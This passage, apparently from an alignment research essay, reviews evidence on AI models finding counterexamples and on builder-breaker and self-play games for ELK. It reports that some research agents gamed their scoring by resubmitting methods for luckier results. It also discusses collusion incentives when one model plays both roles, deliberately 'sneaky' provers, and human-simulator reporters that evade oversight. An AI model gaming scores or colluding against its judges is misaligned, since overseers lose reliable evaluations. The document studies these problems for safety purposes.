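Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern. In one of their tasks, the player sees only the problem and writes test inputs that should catch as many wrong programs as possible. A single input from the human experts caught 56 per cent of them, and one from Qwen3-32B caught 51 per cent. In the other task, the player also sees the particular program it has to break. The humans' rate rose to 93 per cent, while Qwen's was 44 per cent. The two tasks used somewhat different sets of programs, but reading the faulty program seems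 to have helped the humans a lot and the model very little.

Reasoning helped more in the newer results. When Shi and colleagues turned off DeepSeek V3.2's extended reasoning, its success rate fell from 65 to 24 per cent. The agent gained little from the experiments it was allowed to run. With GPT-5-Mini as the underlying model, the full agent broke 51 per cent of the programs, compared with 50 per cent without the component that analyses the program and 47 per cent without the loop that lets it correct failed attempts.

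### Disproving mathematical statements

A mathematical counterexample can be just as easy to check, but early tests didn't always check it. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CounterMATH, a set of 1,216 statements from university textbooks about counterexamples. A typical statement of this kind is that every continuous function has a slope at every point, which is false because the graph of |*x*| has a corner at zero. The main score measures only whether the model correctly calls each statement true or false. OpenAI's o1-preview got 60.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-4o compared the examples in the answers with the textbooks' own and judged that about 40 per cent of o1-preview's were fully consistent with them. A valid counterexample of a different kind from the textbook's might not have counted.

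*Learning to Disprove* (2026) translates these statements into a formal language, which removes the need for a model as judge. The paper reports 1,058 translated problems. Its model, trained to find counterexamples, solved between 63 and 95 more problems than the strongest rival on each of three tests. The paper gives counts instead of percentages because the translated benchmark contains inaccuracies.

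Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* by dropping a condition from undergraduate theorems to make them false. For example, if *n* is prime and divides neither *a* nor *b*, then it does not divide *a* × *b*. Without the condition that *n* is prime, this is false, because 6 divides neither 2 nor 3 but does divide 2 × 3. For each false statement, a model wrote a small program to check whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of these programs' decisions and agreed with 97.7 per cent.

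Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families each found valid counterexamples to 42 to 58 per cent of 201 statements in a single attempt. The test is easier than a random sample because Zouak and colleagues kept only statements for which Gemini 3.1 Pro had already found a counterexample that passed the check.

Their training experiments show why a test needs sound proposals among the broken ones. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate correct counterexamples. Its success rate on false statements rose from 30 to 35 per cent, which could be chance. Meanwhile the share of true theorems it recognised as true fell from 27 per cent to zero, the same score as a player who always answers "broken".

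They then continued the training with rewards from the checking programs. One version of the model earned a reward whenever its answer violated the statement's conclusion, whether or not it met the remaining conditions. Another also got partial credit for meeting those conditions. Both versions broke 50 per cent of the false statements, so a test of only false statements would have scored them equally. But the version without partial credit recognised 65 per cent of the true theorems, while the version with it recognised only 34 per cent.

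### Refuting open conjectures

A model is less likely to have memorized a valid counterexample to an open conjecture than one to a textbook statement, which has a known answer that the model may have read.

*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) describes more than 15 counterexamples that the mathematician Suvrit Sra found with GPT Pro over 12 months. To be included, a counterexample had to refute a statement that was public before anyone looked for one, leave the statement's conditions unchanged, and be independently verifiable. For example, Julius Borcea and Petter Brändén asked in 2009 whether, for a certain class of polynomials, one coefficient can never exceed a fixed multiple of another. GPT-5 Pro found a polynomial in five variables that shows it can. The multiple in this case is 5, and the first coefficient is 7,125, which is more than 5 times the second coefficient (5 × 1,281 =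 6,405).

For a related question, Sra can also explain where the counterexample comes from. It belongs to a family of polynomials with one adjustable number, and a coefficient that should never be negative becomes negative once that number is large enough. This explanation refutes the claim for a range of cases. A breaker in an ELK round needs a similar explanation to defeat a family of strategies and not just the version the builder proposed.

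Sra also lists ten well-known conjectures that other people claim to have disproved with AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. He mentions one further claim, a disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, which apparently failed because the AI system used an object that the conjecture excludes.

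A list of successes can't provide a success rate. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tried to estimate one by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted them all, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro attempted those that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro attempted those left after that. Together the models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. Each answer was then reviewed by another copy of the model that wrote it, and 84 per cent passed. No mathematician verified the answers, so the models may have resolved considerably fewer conjectures.

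Many of the counterexamples were also unimpressive. The reviewing models classified about 60 per cent of those from the first two rounds as ones a specialist would try straight away. One was a graph with a single point, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The researchers had told the models to interpret each conjecture "in the spirit that the authors intended", but the reviewing models still classified many as exploiting a missing condition that the mathematicians had forgotten to write down. The six counterexamples from GPT-6 Astra Pro were more substantial, and the reviewing model rated five of them as non-trivial modifications of known constructions.

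The failed attempts typically included five to eight intermediate results with proofs, and reading them gave Jenne and colleagues the impression that a solution was close. However, neither the length of an attempt nor its number of results predicted whether the next model would succeed.

### Finding errors in research papers

A flaw in a research paper is harder to grade than a failing input, because a reviewer may describe the same mistake in different words or find one that nobody has noticed before. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark that deals with this by using errors the papers' own authors acknowledged. Of its 91 errors, drawn from 83 manuscripts, 59 were corrected in print and 32 led to retractions. The most common types are mistakes in equations or proofs (37) and duplicated figures (27).

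*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55 per cent) when it read each paper once, and 26 (90 per cent) when it ran as part of Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones, has separate agents check each section, and combines their reports.

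In one paper on Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis, the single reading accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. This is close to what a breaker does, because PAT had to notice a doubtful step and then look for a case where it fails.

The best result in the original SPOT study was 21 per cent, but the two results aren't comparable. That study required a close match with the recorded error, whereas Jayaram and colleagues used a model that accepted equivalent descriptions, and one of them checked its decisions. The newer model may also have been trained on some of the corrections and retraction notices. With only 29 errors, PAT's true recall could plausibly be between about 74 and 96 per cent.

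These figures measure recall, and Jayaram and colleagues report no matching figure for precision. Every paper in their set contained an error, so the test couldn't show how often PAT would flag errors in a sound one. They do explain why precision matters. If a model raises ten issues each time it reads a paper, with a one-in-ten chance that one of them is a critical error, then ten readings will find about one critical error and somebody will have to check about 100 issues, which is a precision of 1 per cent.

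The nearest evidence on false alarms comes from two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, which let authors run an earlier version of PAT on their papers before submitting them. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Among the authors who answered a survey, 56 per cent at STOC and 65 per cent at ICML described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. But 12 per cent of the respondents at STOC and 35 per cent at ICML reported that PAT had found a significant error in their theory. Authors may be too quick to reject criticism of their own work, but they have little reason to invent errors in it, so their reports of real errors seem more trustworthy than their ratings of how factual the feedback was.

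### Writing objections to conceptual arguments

LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated critiques, is the closest thing to a test of conceptual objections. It includes ratings of hundreds of model-written objections, but the ratings don't show how good a typical objection is, because the researchers looked for hard cases. The Conceptual Reasoning Index doesn't yet score argument writing either.

Cooper and colleagues expect models to be worse at this kind of work than at mathematics or programming, because training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback. They cite METR's risk report for February and March 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts, but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify and an agent can try many approaches with little effort. DeepSeek-V3's improvement on REFUTE fits this pattern,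 since it came from an easy and reliable check on each attempt.

None of these studies scores models on writing counterexamples to alignment training strategies. Any claim about how well models would do this has to be based on their results in other fields.

### From checkable counterexamples to ELK

Some of the skill should carry over to ELK rounds. Zouak and colleagues made their statements false by dropping a condition, and a breaker often succeeds by noticing that the builder's strategy relies on a condition that isn't guaranteed. For example, the builder's fourth strategy in the ELK report works only if the predictor has variables for human concepts such as "diamond". A model that can find the missing condition in an algebra theorem has a reasonable chance of finding this one, at least when the strategy is clearly written.

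The most serious difference is probably that ELK rounds have no executable test. When o3-mini had to write its own check, most of its claimed counterexamples were false. On REFUTE a program rejected these with almost no effort, but in an ELK round an expert would have to do it. At the LMCA raters' pace, 100 short objections would take one expert between 8 and 25 hours. A breaker with high recall and poor precision could therefore be nearly useless to a small group of alignment researchers, even if it were valuable on REFUTE.

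An ELK counterexample also needs more argument than an input that breaks a program. A program either fails on an input or doesn't, but an ELK breaker has to describe a possible predictor and a bad reporter, and then argue that training could produce that reporter. This is more like finding an error in a paper than finding a polynomial. But even the SPOT errors that PAT looked for were in equations and proofs, where mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step follows.

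Disputed assumptions make the problem worse. A single-point graph can refute a conjecture as written without refuting what the mathematician meant. The ELK equivalent is the reporter that answers "banana" throughout 2022, which Christiano and colleagues ignore. A model that hasn't learned this convention might keep submitting such reporters. Writing down every convention is also hard. Jenne and colleagues used a model to extract the background a reader needs to understand each conjecture, but a reviewing model often judged the result incomplete, even after they revised the instructions and tried stronger models.

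Builder-breaker games also provide far fewer examples to learn from. Zouak and colleagues gave their model about 3,500 practice problems, each with a program to mark the answers. The ELK report contains nine rounds, and ARC's account of its contest adds replies to roughly 16 families of proposals. That is too little material for the same kind of training, but a model could memorise it, so a good score on familiar strategies would be hard to interpret.

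A tester could use small formal worlds, like the vault with three facts, to measure how much the missing check matters. Each model would play the same rounds twice, once with access to the checking program and once with only a description in words. The tester would use the program to mark both versions, so any drop in the score would come from the model having to judge its own counterexamples. The tester could then leave one of the assumptions out of the description to measure how much further the score drops when the model has to guess what the builder meant.

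## Does skill at breaking proposals carry over to building them?

Suppose a model could find a valid counterexample to almost any flawed ELK proposal. Researchers would still need a training strategy that works. Whether the breaker would help them get one depends on three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Good breakers tend to be good builders (correlation).
2. Practice at breaking makes a person or a model better at building (transfer).
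3. A good breaker and a large supply of proposals can together replace a good builder (substitution).

Testing whether skill at breaking correlates with skill at building requires scoring many players in both roles, preferably on different problems, so that knowing one problem well doesn't raise both scores. A correlation is almost guaranteed among AI models because newer models are better at most things, so comparing models of similar general ability would be more informative.

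Testing whether skill at breaking proposals carries over to building them requires an experiment in which some players practise breaking, others put the same effort into something else, and both groups then build proposals. A correlation between the two skills isn't enough, because both may depend on some other ability. Good chess players may also be good at bridge because both games reward concentration, even if practising chess does nothing for their bridge.

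Substitution could work even if the breaker can't build at all. Whether it does depends on how often the proposals include a sound one and how often the breaker misses a flaw.

### Teams that built and broke software

The best human data come from computer security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes three contests from 2015 and 2016 in which most teams both built software and tried to break other teams' software. Teams first had about two weeks to write software, such as a bank and a cash machine that communicate securely, to a published specification. They then spent two weeks reading one another's source code and submitting test cases that exposed defects. A program ran each test on a reference version and on the target, and accepted the test if only the target failed. In the last phase, builders could fix the reported bugs, and their fixes also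 showed when several tests had exposed the same defect.

The scoring encouraged breakers to look for serious and unusual bugs. A security bug earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug, and teams that found the same bug split its points.

Of the 141 teams that tried to break programs, 115 had also built one that qualified. Those 115 teams found about four more security bugs each than the others, after adjusting for team size and contest. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 7.92, so the real difference could be negligible or quite large. Their total breaking scores, which also count ordinary errors, were higher too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

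Parker and colleagues think building a system teaches people how similar systems fail. General ability could also explain the result, since 18 of the 26 teams that didn't qualify had tried to build something and may have been weaker programmers. Nobody assigned teams to roles at random, so the contests can't separate these explanations.

The result also concerns a fairly low level of building skill, because a program had to pass the correctness tests to qualify but didn't have to resist attack. The contests were also meant to measure resistance by counting the distinct bugs found in each program. This didn't work because many builders never fixed anything, and the submitted fixes covered only 23 to 45 per cent of the accepted bug reports. The contests therefore can't show whether the best breakers wrote the most secure programs.

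The choice of programming language did predict security. The odds that breakers found a security bug were about 11 times as high for programs in C or C++ as for programs in safer, statically typed languages, though the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 50. Successful builders also tended to use existing encryption libraries instead of writing their own. A team can make both choices without being good at breaking programs. ELK builders have no library of tested components, so they can't make up for a lack of breaking skill in this way.

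### What a cipher designer thinks

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* that the only way to become a good designer of ciphers is to break a great many of them. His course tells students to spend at least a week attacking a published cipher before they look at the known attack. His own team spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the Twofish cipher when designing it.

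His reason is that anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. So a designer's confidence is worth something only if the designer is good at breaking ciphers.

Schneier's view is a practitioner's judgement, and the customs of his field make it hard to check. He says cryptographers don't take a designer seriously until the designer has broken other people's work, so a good cipher by someone who never had might go unnoticed. Even if breaking skill is necessary for good design, as he argues, it may not be enough. Parker and colleagues warn against assuming that good breakers will be good builders.

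### People who tried to build for ELK

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (Karnofsky, 2022) encouraged people to enter even if they had little background in the field. Holden Karnofsky, who was attempting the contest himself, had almost no formal technical education. In the comments, he estimated that he had spent 10 to 15 hours reading the report, thinking about counterexamples and writing up rough ideas. On 31 March he raised the total to between 20 and 30 hours. He said he had no solutions he was excited about, but that he now understood the report well enough to "nitpick it".

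The Alignment Research Center judged his proposals good enough for prizes, so he built about as well as many of the winners, even though his account can read as though he learned only to break proposals. His account better illustrates how far a prize-winning proposal can be from one that its own author believes in.

Other comments beneath Karnofsky's post suggest that breaking takes more expertise than making a first proposal. A machine learning engineer had two strategies and no counterexamples after two hours of reading. Rohin Shah said he hadn't felt that he was using his background much during the hour he spent on his proposal, "Predict hypothetical sensors", but had relied on it heavily to find the counterexample. Another reader took a week off work and found a strategy that withstood the report's counterexamples to one group of proposals, but a very similar counterexample defeated it.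 These are only a few people's impressions, but like Schneier's remark about ciphers, they suggest that beginners can propose something quickly and may not see what is wrong with it.

ARC also treated building as the better sign of research ability. Karnofsky explained that the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire, and ARC asked entrants for proposals. Mark Xu of ARC commented that a newcomer with a technical background might suit alignment research if they could produce a decent proposal after about 30 hours, a third of them spent reading. He added that failing to do so didn't show that someone was unsuited to it.

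### Training models to criticise

Researchers can test transfer more directly in models, because they control what a model practises. They usually teach a model mathematics from examples by having it imitate correct solutions. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead shows the model a problem with a solution that may be wrong, and trains it to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that solution. The researchers then have the model solve new problems.

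Models trained to critique solutions outperformed models trained to imitate them by 4 to 10 per cent across six sets of mathematics problems. This held for three families of base model. One of the critique-trained models also matched a system trained by reinforcement learning with 140 times as much computation. Practice at criticising solutions appears to have made the models better at producing them.

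However, when GPT-4o critiques a mathematical solution, it often corrects the errors as well as pointing them out. The trained model may therefore have learned mathematics from GPT-4o without becoming better at finding flaws. The study's checks are some evidence against this, since the gains didn't depend much on which model wrote the critiques.

A later study points the other way. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compares a model trained on its own critiques with one trained on critiques by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and finds that the stronger model's critiques give better results. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the percentages correspond to these counts:

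| Source of the critiques | Solved at first | Then corrected | Then spoiled | Solved after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 7 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

The two models solved the same number of problems on the first attempt. Better critiques helped only when the model revised its work, and that difference comes from two problems, so it could be luck. In another comparison in the study, R1's critiques also gave the best results on single attempts, so better critiques may also help without revision.

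Training a model to break proposals can also do harm. When Zouak and colleagues trained a small model to imitate correct counterexamples, it stopped recognising any true theorems as true. A builder with that fault would abandon working strategies.

Mathematics is probably a favourable case for transfer, because finding the mistake in a solution and writing a correct one require much the same calculation. In ELK, breaking and building proposals differ more, because a person could become excellent at inventing human simulators without knowing how to penalise them all.

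### How far apart the skills are in one model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to compare these skills within a single model. They distinguished generating an answer, discriminating between good and bad answers, and writing a critique that explains what is wrong. If a model writes ten summaries and the one it ranks highest is much better than its average, it can recognise quality that it doesn't reliably produce. A model that can tell a summary is bad but can't name a flaw in it is better at discriminating than at critiquing.

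Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques and could use them to improve their own summaries. But even the large models seemed to detect flaws that they didn't describe. A builder-breaker test may miss these flaws, since a breaker gets credit only for a failure it can describe.

Results from newer models show no fixed order among the three skills. On REFUTE, o3-mini was much better at solving programming problems than at breaking wrong programs. In the AIME comparison, both models got more problems right after criticising their own work. On TASTE, most models did no better than chance at picking the research proposal that an experienced researcher preferred, although models can write such proposals fluently. A breaking score therefore can't substitute for a building score, even when the same model plays both roles.

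### Models that build against a benchmark

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner directly measured skill at building in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each method the agents produced was a program that trained the small model for about 30 minutes, so they were literally proposing training strategies. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results.

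Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For every benchmark *b*, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

If the untrained model behaved well 60 per cent of the time and the trained one 90 per cent, the method had closed three quarters of the gap to 100 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.4). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. A method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved or clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

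The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. For all ten failures, the best method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 in all. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

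The comparison favours the agents in several ways, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. For each failure, the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans had about four ideas. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Using a geometric mean also puts first attempts at a disadvantage, because an idea that helps on three benchmarks and slightly hurts on a fourth scores zero. An agent could see which benchmark had fallen and try again.

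Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs one human proposal each and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. Most of the progress apparently came from repeated trial and correction, which would make the quality of the feedback more important than the quality of the first idea. (Some agents also tried to exploit the scoring, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier result. The researchers found and excluded cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs.)

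### Why this says little about ELK

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks can measure them, and contrast them with ELK, where people can't easily supervise the work. Imagining the same agents working on the SmartVault makes the difference clear.

The agents would need a benchmark of correctly labelled scenes, and on every scene that people can label, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer. A training strategy that produced either reporter would close 100 per cent of the gap, so however long the agents searched, the score would never distinguish the honest reporter from the other. A hidden benchmark wouldn't help, because people would have to label that too.

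Researchers can construct test cases where they know more than the overseer does, as Roger and colleagues did with their Python vaults. Agents could certainly improve methods on such cases. But somebody would then have to argue that the improved methods would also work when nobody knows the answer, and further scores can't settle that.

The study is good evidence that models can build when they have a reliable score for whether each attempt worked. In an ELK round, the only comparable feedback comes from the breaker and the judge, so a good breaker might help the builder a great deal even if the breaker has no building skill.

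### Can search replace a builder?

The simplest way to substitute skill at breaking for skill at building is to have a model write many proposals, let a breaker attack them all, and keep the survivors. If proposals are independent and a share *g* of them are sound, it takes 1/*g* tries on average to get a sound one. If *g* is zero, filtering can't help. If *g* is one in a hundred, it takes 100 tries on average, and about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one sound proposal.

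Now suppose that the breaker misses a share *m* of the flawed proposals and never rejects a sound one. The share of survivors that are sound is

*g* ÷ (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *m*).

| | 1 in 10 sound | 1 in 100 sound | 1 in 1,000 sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker misses 20% of flawed proposals | 36% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Breaker misses 5% | 69% | 17% | 2% |
| Breaker misses 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% |

Suppose one proposal in a hundred is sound, and a breaker catches 80 per cent of the flawed ones and passes all the sound ones. A search that stops at the first survivor will stop after about five proposals on average, and the survivor will be flawed 95 per cent of the time. For half the survivors to be sound, the breaker can miss only about 1 per cent of flawed proposals. If it also rejects half of the sound proposals, the expected number of tries before a sound one survives doubles from 100 to 200.

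For ELK, *g* is probably small. None of the 197 entries to ARC's prize solved the problem. If the entries had been independent attempts, the rate of sound proposals would be below about 3 in 197, or 1.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence (by the "rule of three"). Since many entries shared an idea, they may be equivalent to only about 66 independent attempts, which would raise the limit to 4.5 per cent. The rate could also be zero, as Christiano thought it about as likely as not that a worst-case solution doesn't exist. A model might propose better strategies than the contestants did, but nobody has measured that.

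Several breakers can do much better than one if they have different blind spots. If one proposal in a hundred is sound and each breaker independently misses 20 per cent of the flawed ones, 56 per cent of the proposals that survive three breakers will be sound, as will 97 per cent of those that survive five. But if 5 per cent of the flawed proposals contain a flaw that none of the breakers can see, the sound share of survivors can't exceed 17 per cent, however many breakers take part. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots in this way.

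Proposals also needn't be independent. A builder who reads each counterexample can improve the next attempt, as Chen's agents did with their scores, so the rate of sound proposals may rise during the search. But the builder may only learn to satisfy this particular breaker. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client with no training in cryptography who wanted to design his own cipher. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third, but the fourth survived the 40 hours that the contract paid for.

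Schneier thought the client, though happy, was in one sense worse off. His first cipher had been obviously bad. The fourth might be just as breakable, but experts had reported failing to break it, and another expert who looked at it for a few days would probably find nothing either. The repairs had removed only the flaws that this team could find quickly.

Schneier says that most good cryptographic systems came from repeated breaking and fixing. He gives the example of IPSec, a protocol for securing internet traffic, which many people attacked in public while a committee revised it. An ELK search would need a similar variety of breakers. But the builders of IPSec were experts who understood the attacks, so its success doesn't show that breakers can replace builders.

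A breaker that can't replace a builder may still save experts a lot of time. If 10 out of 1,000 proposals are sound, a breaker that misses 20 per cent of the flawed ones would leave 208 for people to read.

### An experiment on transfer

A developer could settle whether breaking practice improves building by training copies of one model in four ways, with the same amount of computation for each:

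- The first copy practises breaking. It earns a reward for valid counterexamples and for declining to attack sound strategies.
- The second reads the same strategies, together with the counterexamples that the first copy found, but never has to find one.
- The third practises on unrelated problems.
- The fourth practises building, to show how much improvement is possible.

The training would use small formal worlds like the vault with three facts, where a program can check every answer. No stronger model would write the critiques, which avoids the main doubt about critique fine-tuning. The developer would then ask each copy to build strategies for new worlds that differ in structure from the training worlds. Each new world should have a known solution, because otherwise a copy could fail simply because none exists.

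The main comparison is between the copy that practised breaking proposals and the copy that only read the material. If the copy that practised builds better proposals, skill at breaking carries over to building. If both copies improve equally over the copy trained on unrelated problems, the material helped and the practice added nothing. The developer should score the first draft and a revised version separately, because a model that improves only at revising has learned to check its work, which is useful but narrower than learning to build.

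The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose reading alone produces working strategies 10 per cent of the time and practice at breaking raises this to 20 per cent. The test would then need about 200 strategies from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It should also repeat the training several times, since a single run might turn out unusually well by chance.

If the effect appeared in the formal worlds, the developer could test for it on informal ELK problems, with expert judges who don't know which copy wrote each strategy. Judging one counterexample to each of 400 strategies, at ten minutes apiece, would take about 67 hours. The gain might not appear on the informal problems, because the formal worlds supply the concepts in advance.

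## What happens when AI models play both sides?

A breaker that practises on a fixed set of strategies eventually runs out of new ones. In self-play, copies of a model, or two paired models, take opposing roles and learn from the outcome, so as one side improves, the other gets harder practice. Self-play produced programs that play Go far better than any human. But a builder-breaker game, unlike Go, has no rules that determine who has won, so it needs a judge, and training will reinforce whatever wins the judge's verdict.

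### One training step

A single step could go as follows:

1. A program picks a problem statement, and the builder writes eight strategies for it.
2. The breaker reads each strategy and writes one counterexample or answers "no break found".
3. The judge upholds or rejects each counterexample.
4. The program turns the verdicts into rewards. It then adjusts both models so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

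Two models that learn only from each other may settle on odd phrasing that the judge happens to score highly, so developers usually add a penalty that grows as a model's answers become less probable under the model it started from. The players may also cycle, with each new builder beating the latest breaker but losing to an older one. Keeping old opponents in the game helps reduce this cycling.

The simplest rewards make the game zero-sum, which means that one side gains exactly what the other loses:

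| Outcome | Builder | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Judge upholds the counterexample | −1 | +1 |
| Judge rejects the counterexample | +1 | −1 |
| "No break found" | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the breaker assigns probability *p* to the judge upholding its counterexample. Its expected payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from attacking and 0 from declining, so it should attack only when *p* is above one half.

If the developer instead rewards upheld objections without penalizing rejected ones, the breaker's expected score from attacking is *p*, so it should attack whenever it has any chance of success. Suppose its best counterexample has a 10 per cent chance of being upheld against each of 100 strategies. Attacking them all would, on average, lose it 80 points under the first rule and earn it 10 under the second, and the judge would have to read 90 bad counterexamples.

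The zero-sum rewards encourage the builder to make sound strategies look broken, because a builder with a sound strategy gets a point if the breaker attacks it wrongly and nothing if the breaker declines to attack. Giving the builder a point in both cases would remove this incentive, but the breaker would then lose a point by declining, the same as for a false accusation, and so would always attack. If the builder gets *s* points when the breaker declines, the breaker should attack when *p*, the probability that the strategy is broken, is greater than (1 − *s*)/2.

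The developer can avoid this by giving up the zero-sum rule and rewarding the builder for every strategy that survives, while the breaker still gets 0 for declining. But that change creates a risk of collusion if one model plays both roles and is trained on their combined reward. The combined reward is 1 when the breaker declines and 0 otherwise, so declining earns the most. Under zero-sum rewards, the combined reward is always 0, so cooperation between the roles cannot raise it.

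### Games with known answers

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a "self-play critic" with rewards much like those in the table. One copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrites a correct step in the solution to a mathematics problem so that it contains a subtle error. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution through that step and decides whether the step is right. The critic gets +1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it, and the first copy gets the opposite.

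The writer could cheat by producing a step that isn't wrong, so the researchers test each altered step. They have a third model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the model succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time from the original and never from the altered one. The writer also loses a point if its step fails this test.

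On ProcessBench, where people had marked which steps were wrong, the critic's average score rose from 70.8 per cent before self-play to 76.8 after one round and 77.7 after two. On another benchmark, PRM800K, the first round raised the share of errors it caught from 74 to 86 per cent but lowered the share of correct steps it accepted from 68 to 59. After the second round, the critic caught 77 per cent of errors and accepted 75 per cent of correct steps, so it would have seemed to get worse in that round if tested only on errors.

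That second round worked only because the researchers changed the opponents. When the latest writer played the latest critic, the writer won 13 per cent of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8 to 72.0. The researchers got the better result by having the writer play the older critic, which it beat 32.5 per cent of the time. They suspect that the critic learns little new from lopsided games.

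Players can also learn to make their work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a prover to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller verifier to estimate whether each solution was correct. They prompted the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned a reward for a correct solution that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover earned one for an incorrect solution that convinced it. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, using the known answers as labels, and repeated the process.

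Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the sneaky solutions went from obvious blunders to small slips, such as one wrong translation of words into an equation. People given 45 seconds to check each helpful solution also became more accurate as the models' training went on. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions became very hard for people to follow. This suggests that a builder facing a weaker breaker or judge could produce clearer but somewhat worse strategies.

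### A second check on the critic

A critic may be right that a proof is flawed and wrong about where the flaw is. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this when they trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier lists the problems it finds and gives a score *s*′, and its reward is

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

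where *s* is the mathematicians' score. A verifier that gives a bad proof 0 because of an invented error gets the full reward.

The researchers therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether each stated problem is real and justifies the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented flaw now lowers the verifier's reward even when its score is right. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and those ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

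The proof writer also has to assess its own work. It writes a proof and an analysis of that proof, and its reward is

0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its analysis).

If the proof is worthless, the writer scores 0.24 for correctly explaining why and nothing for claiming it is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate analysis scores 1. The verifier gains nothing from the writer's failure, so the game isn't zero-sum. The writer does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before anyone else sees them.

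With a lot of computation, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and used those to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results, so these scores don't depend on the model's evaluation of its own proofs.

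A builder-breaker game could use the second check almost unchanged. One judge would decide whether the strategy fails, and another would decide whether the breaker's scenario is the reason. This would matter most for ELK strategies, because nearly all the published ones fail, so a breaker can correctly say that one fails without understanding why.

### Programs that fight each other

The newest of these experiments, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), uses no trained critic. GPT-4.1 mini writes programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The model rewrites programs thousands of times without any change to its weights, and the simulator keeps those that fight best.

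The researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96 per cent of the human programs. On average, a single specialist beat or tied only 28 per cent, so most had learned to beat one opponent.

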